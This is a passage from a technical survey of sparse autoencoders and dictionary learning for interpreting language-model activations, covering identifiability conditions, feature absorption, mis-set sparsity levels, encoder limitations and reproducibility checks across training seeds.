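| Differences between texts | Paired texts, without concept labels | The concepts that differ in each pair | Activations are linear in the concepts |
| Classes of behaviour | The model's outputs, sorted into classes | The concepts that separate two classes | Class log-probabilities are linear in the concepts |

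Time order is the easiest information to obtain, but it may not work for a language model's activations, because moving from one token to the next may change many features. Classes of behaviour are also easy to obtain, because the model produces the outputs itself. They suit a narrow question, such as what separates refusals from compliance, and the number of classes limits how many concepts they can reveal. Finding out whether those concepts cause the behaviour inside the network requires a separate test.

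Paired texts take more work, but they let the researcher separate features that usually occur together in ordinary text. For example, if a "dog" feature occurs only with "animal", the researcher can change a dog to a cat in the second text, which removes "dog" but keeps "animal".

The theorems on mechanism sparsity and sparse perturbations do not cover superposition because, like those on sparse maps, they require an injective map. Sparse dictionary learning on differences can allow more concepts than dimensions, under the same spark condition and data requirements as before, but it can find only concepts that change in some pair. A full inventory of a layer's features therefore still requires ordinary activations, while pairs are better for studying a limited set of concepts that the researcher can vary.

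## Checking the assumptions on a network's activations

An inventory of a layer's features, drawn from ordinary activations, relies on the theorems about sparse codes. Those theorems assume that:

1. each data point is a sum of one-dimensional atoms;
2. each point uses few atoms, and the analyst's limit on their number is right;
3. the atoms occur in varied combinations;
4. the atoms are distinct enough to tell apart;
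5. the learned dictionary rebuilds the data almost exactly.

An analyst can measure something relevant to each assumption, but usually only on the learned dictionary, because the true atoms and codes are hidden.

### Features with more than one dimension

An SAE describes each feature by one direction and one number. It can represent a place on a map by treating latitude and longitude as separate features, but it has difficulty with features that don't split up in this way. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Breeds of dog, each with its own direction, are reducible in the second way, while a circle is irreducible.

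If a feature's values fill a circle evenly, no set of one-dimensional atoms is the correct one. An SAE can place many atoms around the circle and use one at a time. With 12 evenly spaced atoms, this leaves about 2% of the variance in that plane unexplained, but rotating all 12 together by any angle gives an equally good dictionary.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE atoms with similar directions and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. They then measured how close each group came to being reducible. In GPT-2 small, three of 1,000 groups arranged the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in order around circles. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility, respectively. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

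Larger models also use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers replaced the circular part of an early-layer activation with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer did.

Seven points on a circle may, however, be separate points rather than parts of a continuous ring. If they are separate, a sparse dictionary needs only seven atoms to represent them, and rotating those atoms would make the fit worse. Engels and colleagues found some evidence of continuity in Mistral 7B, where describing a time as "very early" on a given day moved the activation towards the previous day, and "very late" moved it towards the next.

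Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduce these shifts but dispute that the arcs between the days mean anything. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by at most about a minute, whereas an equally large move outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was ambiguous between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle and stayed close to the line for one of the days.

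This evidence favours seven separate states, which one-dimensional atoms can describe. The seven atoms may still violate the spark condition, because any four of them are linearly dependent if they all lie in three dimensions. This matters less if no two day atoms are ever active together. The result also concerns one concept with only seven values, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work. It is unclear how common irreducible features are. Engels and colleagues found few they could interpret, and could not tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

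### The wrong number of active atoms

Every SAE has a setting that controls L0, the average number of atoms active per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE learns incorrect atoms when L0 is set incorrectly, although researchers often treat the setting as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

They generated data from 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with correlations between the features and an average of 11 active at a time. They then trained SAEs with three values of L0.

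| L0 of the SAE | Learned atoms |
|---|---|
| 5 | All are mixtures of correlated features |
| 11 (correct) | All match the true features |
| 18 | Many are correct, others are mixtures |

With an L0 of 5, the learned dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Training to reduce the error therefore moves the dictionary away from the true one, so the failure did not come from poor training.

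An example with two features, A and B, shows why. Suppose their directions are perpendicular, both have strength 1, and A is active in half of the cases where B is. If the SAE can use only one atom per point, the true atom for B reconstructs B exactly when B occurs alone but leaves out A when both occur, so the average squared error over these cases is 0.5. Tilting the atom 30 degrees towards A lowers the average to 0.19.

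A small mistake in L0 is enough to cause mixing. In data with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true dictionary with L0 set to 1.8. Four of the atoms drifted towards the fifth feature when it was positively correlated with theirs, and away from it when the correlation was negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, in their model, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. This undermines the common practice of preferring the SAE with the lowest error at a given L0, because it would reject the true dictionary when that L0 is too low.

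Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose checking it indirectly with the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. Mixing the same features into many atoms makes those atoms more alike, and in the simulations this average was lowest at the correct L0. The check relies on the true atoms being close to perpendicular.

They applied the check to SAEs with 32,768 atoms, trained on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. The average cosine rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a classifier uses only a few atoms. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse. For one Gemma layer, the cosine curve was almost flat over a wide range, so the check is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the right one. There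 may be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some Gemma atoms seemed active too often and others too rarely.

### When the sparsest explanation is wrong

Even with the right L0, sparsity can favour a false dictionary if the true features form a hierarchy. Suppose a child feature is active only when its parent is, as with "dog" and "animal" earlier, and that both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. A false dictionary could keep the parent atom but replace the child atom with the sum of the two.

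| Data point | Share of data | True code | Code with the merged atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | no active atoms | no active atoms |
| Parent only | 20% | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | parent, child | merged atom |
| Average number of active atoms | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every point exactly, but the false one is sparser and also does better under a penalty on coefficient size. For a point with both features, the true code's coefficients add up to 2, while the merged atom needs a coefficient of 1, or 1.41 if every atom must have unit length.

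Because the ratio of the two strengths is fixed here, sparsity selects the wrong direction for the child. If the strengths varied freely, sparsity would leave the child's direction undetermined.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). They trained an SAE on data with the frequencies in the table, plus two independent features. The SAE recovered the independent features but learned the merged atom, and its parent atom was inactive whenever the child was present. For example, an atom that seems to represent "animal" would not activate for dogs.

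Even when each feature sometimes occurs without the other, as the uniqueness theorems require, a standard SAE may still mix them through absorption. In another simulation, the child occurred without its parent in 5% of its appearances, but the parent atom's coefficient still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever the child was present.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in language models using the first letter of a word as the parent feature, because its labels are known. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that predicts the letter from the activations, and compared it with SAE atoms. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, an atom appeared to represent "starts with S" but stayed inactive for the word "short". A second atom, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main atom's. But it was about five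 times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Removing the "short" atom affected the model's ability to name the first letter much more than removing any other atom did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first subtracted the S direction from the atom. This suggests that the model uses a common S direction for "short" and other words, and that the SAE has split that direction among atoms.

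To compute their absorption rate, they take the words that the probe classifies correctly and find the share for which the main letter atoms are all inactive and one other atom, aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more frequent in SAEs with more atoms or a lower L0. The rate probably underestimates absorption because it ignores cases where the main atom is weakly active or several atoms share the letter's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a graded score that counts such partial contributions, and applies it to families of concepts as well as letters.

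Raising L0 is not a complete solution either. In the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers, single atoms tracked first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50, far below the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favour for the same model. At a higher L0, the letter atoms were active for more of the words that start with their letter, but also for more words that don't. The two studies used different SAEs, but the best L0 may also depend on the feature.

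All these measurements require a parent feature that the researcher can label in advance. If an atom has no independent label, the researcher can't tell whether a gap comes from absorption or from the feature being narrower than expected.

### How distinct the atoms are

The largest pairwise cosine between dictionary atoms gives a quick test of the spark condition, but the test is inconclusive for dictionaries of realistic size. The average cosine is even less informative about individual atoms, because 32,768 atoms form 537 million pairs and thousands of near-duplicates would barely change it. Tests of restricted isometry on sampled groups of atoms reveal more about sparse combinations.

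The cosines between learned atoms may also differ from those between the true features. In the hierarchy example, the parent and child are perpendicular, but the parent and the merged atom are 45 degrees apart. Similar atoms may reflect similar features, absorption, or many atoms covering one multi-dimensional feature.

Features can sometimes be recovered even when the spark condition fails. Two atoms that point in opposite directions are linearly dependent, but if coefficients cannot be negative, the sign of the data along their line shows which one is active. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for two features stored in a single dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's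 variance unexplained.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The theorems that allow for noise require a small error on every data point, but SAEs leave a substantial error. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reports that a public SAE with 24,576 atoms leaves 14% of the variance unexplained in layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

If the activations are scaled so that their typical distance from the mean is 1, this corresponds to a typical error of √0.14, or 0.37. In the simplest case of Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, with one active atom per point and coefficients of at least 0.5, that error would allow each atom to be off by 0.37/0.5 = 0.75. A learned atom could then point 48 degrees away from the true one. The theorem may not apply at such a large error, and the constants for dozens of active atoms are usually worse.

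Some of the error comes from the training objective and would remain even with the true dictionary. A penalty on the size of the coefficients makes each of them smaller than exact reconstruction requires. At an optimum, the remaining error along an active atom equals the strength of the penalty. For the GPT-2 SAE, Dorrell calculated a penalty strength of 2.32 from the training settings and measured a median error of 2.38 along the active atoms.

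The rest is harder to interpret because it may contain noise, features that the dictionary lacks, or structure that no sum of fixed directions can describe. Chanin and colleagues cite an analysis by Engels and others that found linear features do not account for all of it. Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can leave out a real feature if that feature varies widely enough while each atom is inactive, and that a stronger penalty makes this easier. A feature's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it. Low error does not prove that a dictionary is correct either, since the false dictionary with an L0 of 5 had a lower error than the true one.

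### Optimal dictionaries without a sparse model

These problems raise the question of what dictionary learning finds when the data follow no sparse model. Dorrell answers it for an objective equal to the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, with nonnegative coefficients and atoms of unit length. Without assuming anything about how the data arose, Dorrell examines which dictionaries can be local optima, meaning that no small change lowers the objective.

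One resulting condition applies to every pair of atoms. Let θ be the angle between atoms i and j, and let zⱼ be the coefficient of atom j. At an optimum,

1 − cos θ ≤ the largest value of zⱼ / (average of zⱼ) among data points where atom i is inactive.

Atom j must sometimes be active enough without atom i, and if the two atoms point in similar directions, they must also sometimes be inactive together. Dorrell derives this condition by making small changes to atom i's coefficients and letting the dictionary adjust. Coefficients cannot fall below zero, so the data points where atom i is inactive limit which changes are possible.

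In a strict hierarchy, the child is never active without its parent, so the right-hand side is zero when i is the parent, and the condition fails unless the two atoms are identical. Absorption fixes this by removing the hierarchy. In the earlier example, the merged atom is active for 5% of points, always without the parent atom. Its coefficient therefore reaches 20 times its average, and the condition requires only 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces an atom for "dog" with mutually exclusive atoms for separate breeds, which also removes the hierarchy.

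Dorrell tested the condition on the GPT-2 SAE, using text like its training data, and found no violations among the 3,700 frequently active atoms, which form about 14 million ordered pairs. The test is lenient, because a single word on which the child atom is active without the parent can be enough to pass. The objective rules out strict hierarchies whether or not the network has them, so their absence from the learned codes does not show that the true supports are varied.

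The condition is more useful for checking whether an SAE suits a new data set. When Dorrell applied the layer-8 SAE to layer 6, 22 pairs violated it, and at layer 4, 146 did. Violations also appeared on French and German text and on computer code. On French text, an atom that normally responds to French words inside English sentences was active so often that a grammatical atom was never active without it. This hierarchy was absent from the training data and arose only because the text was unfamiliar to the SAE.

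The theory also covers factors that are not sparse. When the data consist of one varying number, one atom is optimal if the penalty is small and the number is at its minimum more than half of the time. Otherwise the optimum has two atoms that point in opposite directions, one for high values and one for low values. This matches Sun and colleagues' finding that SAEs for Gemma 2 contain such pairs, with each atom active on 10% to 50% of inputs. A pair of opposite atoms could thus represent either two features that never occur together or the two halves of a single dense factor, and the codes look the same in both cases.

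Finally, the objective does not determine a natural number of atoms. Suppose a point equals 3A₁ + 4A₂, where A₁ and A₂ are perpendicular atoms. Its coefficients add up to 7, but a new atom in the point's direction would need a coefficient of only 5. If atoms are plentiful, the best dictionary therefore uses at most one atom per point. It needs an atom for every direction in which data points lie from the constant that the decoder adds, though points very close to that constant need none. Real SAEs are far too small to reach this limit, but it explains why features keep splitting as dictionaries grow. Finer atoms in a wider SAE do not by themselves show that the network distinguishes those finer features.

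Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they assume an ideal encoder that finds the best code for every point. They do not directly cover SAEs that cap the number of active atoms, but the conclusion about hierarchies probably extends to them, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in those SAEs too.

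## When training misses a solution that is unique

Even when only one dictionary fits the data with sufficiently sparse codes, training can return a different dictionary, or the right dictionary with the wrong codes. This failure has four possible causes, which produce different symptoms.

| Cause | Sign on synthetic data, where the truth is known | Sign on a network's activations |
|---|---|---|
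| The objective has its optimum at a wrong solution | Training that starts at the true solution moves away from it, and the loss falls | None that is reliable |
| Gradient descent stops short of the optimum | The trained SAE has a higher loss than the true solution | A fresh start or revived atoms lower the loss |
| The encoder cannot compute the right codes | A separate search for each point's code, using the same dictionary, gives better codes | The same search rebuilds the points better with equally few atoms |
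| The sample is too small | Recovery improves with more data | The loss is higher on new data than on the training data |

For an SAE, the true solution means the true dictionary together with the best encoder for it. The causes can combine, since a wrong dictionary may give a lower loss than the true one if the encoder cannot compute the right codes.

### Objectives that favour another dictionary

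In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, shown in the table's first row, the atoms drifted away from the true dictionary because L0 was too low. The objective in that test rewards codes sparser than the true ones, as it does in the feature absorption that Chanin and colleagues described. Too little pressure towards sparsity causes the opposite problem.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an SAE with no sparsity penalty and no added constants, whose encoder and decoder use the same directions. Its code for a data point y is ReLU(Aᵀy), where the columns of A are the atoms and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. They prove that the true atoms minimize the loss in the limit where features become extremely rare, provided no two atoms are less than 90 degrees apart. If the SAE has exactly as many atoms as features, this optimum is unique up to reordering.

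The proof works because almost every data point then contains at most one feature. If that feature has strength 0.7, its own atom responds with 0.7. Every other atom's response is zero or negative, so ReLU sets it to zero.

Both conditions are restrictive. A d-dimensional space has room for at most 2d directions that are all at least 90 degrees apart, so the theorem covers no more than 1,536 features in a 768-dimensional layer. If features occurred independently and a point contained only one on average, about a quarter of the points would still contain two or more.

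Another theorem in the same paper cannot hold in general. According to it, features arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons need not be rare for the true atoms to minimize the loss, although the codes may be wrong. One counterexample is the three vectors 120 degrees apart, with an SAE that has four atoms. When two features are active at strength 1, each of their atoms responds with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the true dictionary rebuilds the point at half its length. A dictionary of two perpendicular axes and their opposites has zero loss, because every point is the sum of its parts along those axes. The axes can have any orientation, so none of the four atoms has to be a true one.

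In d dimensions, the positive and negative coordinate axes form a wrong dictionary of 2d atoms that can reconstruct every point, whatever the true features are. Many SAEs have far more than 2d atoms, so low reconstruction error alone cannot identify the true dictionary. Only a sparsity requirement rules out the axes, because they need about d active atoms for every point.

In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the SAE's code is wrong because of the data, not the training. Two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE reports 0.2 and 0. Both codes give the same data point, so no method could tell them apart.

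*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) studies SAEs with separate encoder and decoder directions and assumes that features are so rare that each can be treated as occurring alone. The loss is then zero exactly when every feature, on its own, passes through the encoder and decoder unchanged. This can happen even if no atom matches a feature.

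For example, suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has the atoms (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which are also its encoder directions. The first feature activates the first two atoms at 0.71 each, which reconstructs (1, 0). The second feature activates the first and third atoms at 0.71 each, which reconstructs (0, 1). The reconstruction loss is zero, but every atom is 45 degrees away from the nearest feature.

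This solution uses two atoms to represent what one true feature could represent. If the SAE could keep only its largest coefficient, zero loss would require each feature to be a multiple of a single atom. Hillar and Sommer's argument for k = 1 would then guarantee that the dictionary contains every true feature. Zero-loss solutions that recover none of the true features are therefore mainly a danger when the limit on active atoms is too loose.

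Tang and colleagues' simulations fit this reading. Their data had 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with about 10 active at a time. A TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest coefficients for each point, recovered every feature with k = 32, 94% with k = 64 and 87% with k = 128. An SAE that only penalizes the size of the coefficients recovered none. It may have done better than this score suggests, because the researchers compared the features with the SAE's encoder directions rather than its atoms, and an encoder direction may have to differ from its atom to cancel interference.

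They also propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some encoder directions and atoms towards features the analyst already knows. In the main simulation, anchoring raised recovery of the remaining features from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK, which limits the number of active atoms across a batch of points instead of for each point. Recovery stayed at zero for the SAE with only a penalty. For real image embeddings, they had no known features, so they anchored atoms to the average embeddings of image classes, which may not be features of the network.

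*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that the objective can favour merged and split features over the true ones even with the exact distribution of the data, so better training or more data may not fix the error. The paper also distinguishes finding a feature's direction from finding the points on which it is active, and success at one does not in general imply success at the other.

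### Descent that stops too soon

Even if the true solution has the lowest loss, gradient descent may not reach it. In a small example from Tang and colleagues, the features are again (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they occur one at a time. The SAE has two neurons and keeps only the larger response. Neuron 1 has the encoder direction (1, 1) and the atom (½, ½). Neuron 2 is dead, with all its weights at zero.

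1. Either feature makes neuron 1 respond with 1, so the SAE returns (½, ½) for both. The errors are (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Each has a squared length of ½, so the total loss is 1.
2. Moving the atom towards one feature moves it away from the other. The two errors cancel, and the gradient for the atom is zero.
3. Each error is perpendicular to the atom, so a slightly stronger or weaker response would not reduce it. The gradient for the encoder direction is also zero.
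4. Neuron 2 never responds, so small changes to either its encoder direction or its atom have no effect. Its gradient is zero too.

Descent that starts at this point never moves, although giving each feature its own neuron would reduce the loss to zero.

However, the loss stays at 1 if neuron 1's encoder direction and atom turn together towards (1, 0), so this point is not a strict local minimum. Once they are aligned with (1, 0), neuron 1 does not respond to (0, 1), and a revived neuron 2 could learn the second feature. Keeping only the larger response makes it harder for training to leave this point. In an SAE that kept every positive response, giving neuron 2 a small encoder direction and atom along (1, −1) would immediately lower the loss. Here that change has no effect, because neuron 1 always responds more strongly.

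Tang and colleagues prove that such solutions are common when features are rare. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the neurons so that some neuron gets at least two, there is a solution with that division and a positive loss. Neither small changes to the encoder alone nor any change to the decoder alone can reduce this loss. The theorem does not cover how often gradient descent ends up at one of these solutions.

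A practical test is to reset dead neurons during training and see whether the loss falls. Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3.1 8B. The final loss was lower than without resets, so standard training had not reached the lowest possible loss. The lower loss does not show that the revived atoms were true features.

No efficient training method is likely to find the solution in every case, because finding the sparsest code for a point is NP-hard even with a known dictionary, and dictionary learning is NP-hard too. But these results concern the worst case, and theorists have found broad classes of problems that efficient algorithms can solve.

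In 2012, Spielman, Wang and Wright gave an algorithm that provably recovers a dictionary of n atoms in n dimensions if the codes are random and have at most about √n nonzero entries. Sun, Qu and Wright later allowed a constant fraction of the entries to be nonzero. They showed that, with enough data, a suitable objective for finding one atom at a time has no false local minima. In 2015, Arora and colleagues proved that simple alternating updates can learn dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions if the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the codes are sparse enough and the starting point is good.

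*Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* (2018) built on this work to prove that gradient descent converges for autoencoders on several kinds of data. The proof requires the encoder's codes to stay consistent with the true codes, which depends on the activation function and the added constants. In a 768-dimensional layer, √n is about 28, and constants and logarithms can lower the limit further.

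### Encoders that cannot compute the code

Classical dictionary learning searches for the best code for each data point separately. An SAE instead learns one function that turns any point into a code, which is called amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

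The three vectors 120 degrees apart show why a standard encoder falls short. Let A₁ point straight up, A₂ down to the right and A₃ down to the left. If coefficients cannot be negative and at most two are nonzero, each point (p, q) in the plane has exactly one code. The correct coefficient of A₁ is

q + |p|/√3, or zero if this is negative.

An SAE has to compute this number by applying ReLU to a weighted sum of p and q plus a constant. Such a function has one flat region and one slope, but |p| has a different slope on each side of zero. At the point (0.17, 0.30), from one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the correct code is (0.4, 0.2, 0), but an encoder that uses the atoms as its directions returns (0.3, 0, 0). An encoder with a hidden layer could compute |p| exactly.

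O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove a general version in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. If any combination of up to k atoms can be active, with k at least 2 and more atoms than dimensions, a standard SAE encoder must have a nonzero amortisation gap. This is true even if the dictionary satisfies the restricted isometry property, which would let a better method recover the codes. The gap arises because the encoder's outputs before ReLU vary in only as many dimensions as the data, which is too few to produce every sparse code correctly.

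The theorem does not establish how large the gap is. It also covers all sparse codes at once, so it is compatible with proofs that simple encoders succeed on particular distributions or from good starting points.

O'Neill and colleagues isolated the encoder from the dictionary by training it directly on the true codes. Their data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. Encoders with a hidden layer predicted the codes better than the standard SAE encoder did.

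*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 workshop paper, derives upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes. The upper bound depends on how similar the atoms are and how sparse the codes are. The lower bound comes from instability in the interaction between the encoder and decoder. According to the paper, codes can be wrong even if the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact. Under the spark condition, this can happen only if the SAE's codes have more than k active atoms, so an analyst should check the codes' density as well as the reconstruction error.

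Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, measured how much the encoder contributed to the failure by replacing it with FISTA, an algorithm that finds a code for each point by repeatedly correcting the code and shrinking its coefficients towards zero. With the true dictionary, FISTA reached a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of at least 0.95 for problems with 50 to 10,000 factors. With an SAE's dictionary, it did barely better than the SAE's own encoder, because many learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

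This result shows that the dictionary is the main limit, but it does not rule out the encoder as a cause, because the SAE learned its dictionary with that encoder in place. An atom reduces the training loss only if the encoder can activate it on the right points, so the dictionary may adapt to the encoder's mistakes. A better encoder added after training cannot correct the atoms. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026) reports that relying less on a shared encoder reduced several problems, including absorption, splitting and dead atoms.

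*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) may describe a case where training misses a unique solution. The data had 256 random features in 64 dimensions, with an average of eight or fewer active at a time. Any 64 of the feature vectors are linearly independent, so codes with up to 32 active features are unique. Yet none of 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their codes were 10 to 28 times too dense. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its closest learned atom ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings.

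More training barely improved the match. In the best-matching setting for SAEs with 256 atoms, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729, and training on small random batches gave 0.739. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 SAEs on small batches. None recovered the dictionary, though 1,100 of them had too few atoms to do so. These results make slow training an unlikely explanation, but Plascencia leaves the cause open.

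A rough calculation suggests that training misses the solution because of the encoder. When the data's features are independent, eight are active on average with a mean strength of 1.5, so the true coefficients add up to about 12. A dictionary of 64 axes and their opposites also rebuilds every point exactly, but its coefficients add up to about 27. At the largest penalty Plascencia used, 0.01 per unit, the true codes therefore lower the penalty term by only 0.15. The reconstruction term is half the squared error, and it would average 9.3 if the SAE returned zero for every point. The true codes lose their advantage if the encoder's mistakes leave a reconstruction loss of more than 1.6% of that 9.3.

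A one-layer encoder is unlikely to be that accurate. Active features have strengths between 1 and 2, and interference from other active features typically changes an atom's response by about 0.5. The best solution this SAE can reach is therefore probably a dense code, even though a separate search for each point would favour the true codes.

### Samples that are too small

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the amount of data, using 100 factors in 47 dimensions with 10 active at a time. Classical dictionary learning with FISTA improved from an MCC of about 0.5 to about 0.98 once it had 1,000 data points. The SAEs did not catch up however much data they had, so a shortage of data does not explain their lower scores.

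The figure of 1,000 is also far below Hillar and Sommer's theoretical guarantee, which for this problem is about 190 trillion points when they are drawn at random from every support. But with 5,000 factors, the classical method failed too, and its atoms had a cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

For nonlinear mixing, Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives how the required sample size n grows:

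n ∝ (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ).

Here d is the number of factors, ε is the allowed error (an MCC of at least 1 − ε), δ is the allowed probability of failure, and Δ measures how informative an auxiliary variable is about the factors. Halving the allowed error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of factors takes about twice as much. The formula leaves out a constant, so it does not give an exact number of samples. It relies on the auxiliary variable rather than on sparsity, and Jiang notes that work on sparsity constraints has not addressed sample size.

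The main theorem assumes that training finds the best fit to the sample. The theory predicts that the error falls in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the sample size, so 100 times as much data should make the error 10 times smaller. Gradient descent did not achieve this in Jiang's simulations. In the first configuration where the error fell at all, the exponent was −0.0014, and at that rate 100 times as much data would reduce the error by less than 1%. When more data makes so little difference, the analyst should look for a problem with the objective, the descent or the encoder.

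### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it can be to separate these causes. The true features were 3,200 random unit vectors in 100 dimensions. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with positive coefficients mostly near 1 and no noise. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data.

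The codes are unique. With probability one, any 100 of the random vectors are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for codes with up to 50 active features. The number of active features varies from point to point with a standard deviation of only about 4.5, so it almost never exceeds 50.

The researchers tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each atom, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of several sizes.

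| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance.

TopK's success shows that a one-layer encoder can be good enough to learn this dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict sparsity limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. The other designs could have a different optimum, or their training could have stopped too soon. Starting a BatchTopK SAE from the TopK solution would help distinguish these explanations. The problem would be the training if the atoms stayed in place, but if they drifted away while the loss fell, it would be the objective, including the limits that the encoder places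 on it.

Even with the right dictionary, the encoder may not produce the right codes here. If it uses the true atoms as its directions, an active feature produces a response of about 1, and interference from the other 19 active features typically changes this by about 0.5. The same interference pushes the responses of dozens of the 3,180 inactive atoms above 1, so the encoder would often select the wrong atoms.

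A separate search for each point's code might fail too. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, such a search needed roughly 2k ln(m/k) dimensions to find k active atoms among m. For this experiment that is about 200, twice the number available. Standard algorithms can therefore fail to find a code even when it is unique.

In the long-tailed version, which is meant to resemble language models, the most frequent features occur in about one point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were frequent ones. If the 43% that TopK recovered were exactly the most frequent features, the missing 57% would account for only 1.4% of all activations, so leaving them out would hardly affect the loss.

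Rare features appear in few examples and have little weight in the objective. More data of the same kind adds examples without changing that weight. If the extra data improves recovery, the sample was too small. If recovery improves only after the analyst gives rare features a larger share of the data, their low weight in the objective is the more likely cause of the failure.

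## Retraining to see whether the same dictionary returns

For real activations, the analyst has no true dictionary to compare an SAE with, but can train a second SAE and compare the two. Both runs use the same data and settings and differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. If the data and the objective determine one dictionary and training finds it, both runs must return that dictionary, up to reordering and rescaling.

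When runs with different seeds disagree, at least one of them has not found a unique correct dictionary, either because training missed it or because there isn't one. Agreement is weaker evidence because it bears on statistical identifiability, not structural identifiability. Two runs can share an error caused by the objective, such as mixing features when L0 is too low, because the objective is the same for every seed.

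### Matching the atoms

The order of the atoms is arbitrary, so the analyst has to match them before comparing two dictionaries. The usual method computes the cosine between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. A faster method matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which lets several atoms share a partner. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the two methods matched almost exactly the same atoms on GPT-2.

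Researchers then report either the average cosine or the share of atoms whose cosine exceeds a threshold, usually 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since in 768 dimensions the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given atom typically has a cosine of about 0.15. But a threshold of 0.7 allows matched atoms to differ by up to 46 degrees. The merged atom in the earlier hierarchy example has a cosine of 0.71 with the true child atom, so the two would count as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both figures and adds a stricter count, which also requires the encoder directions to match.

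### How many atoms return

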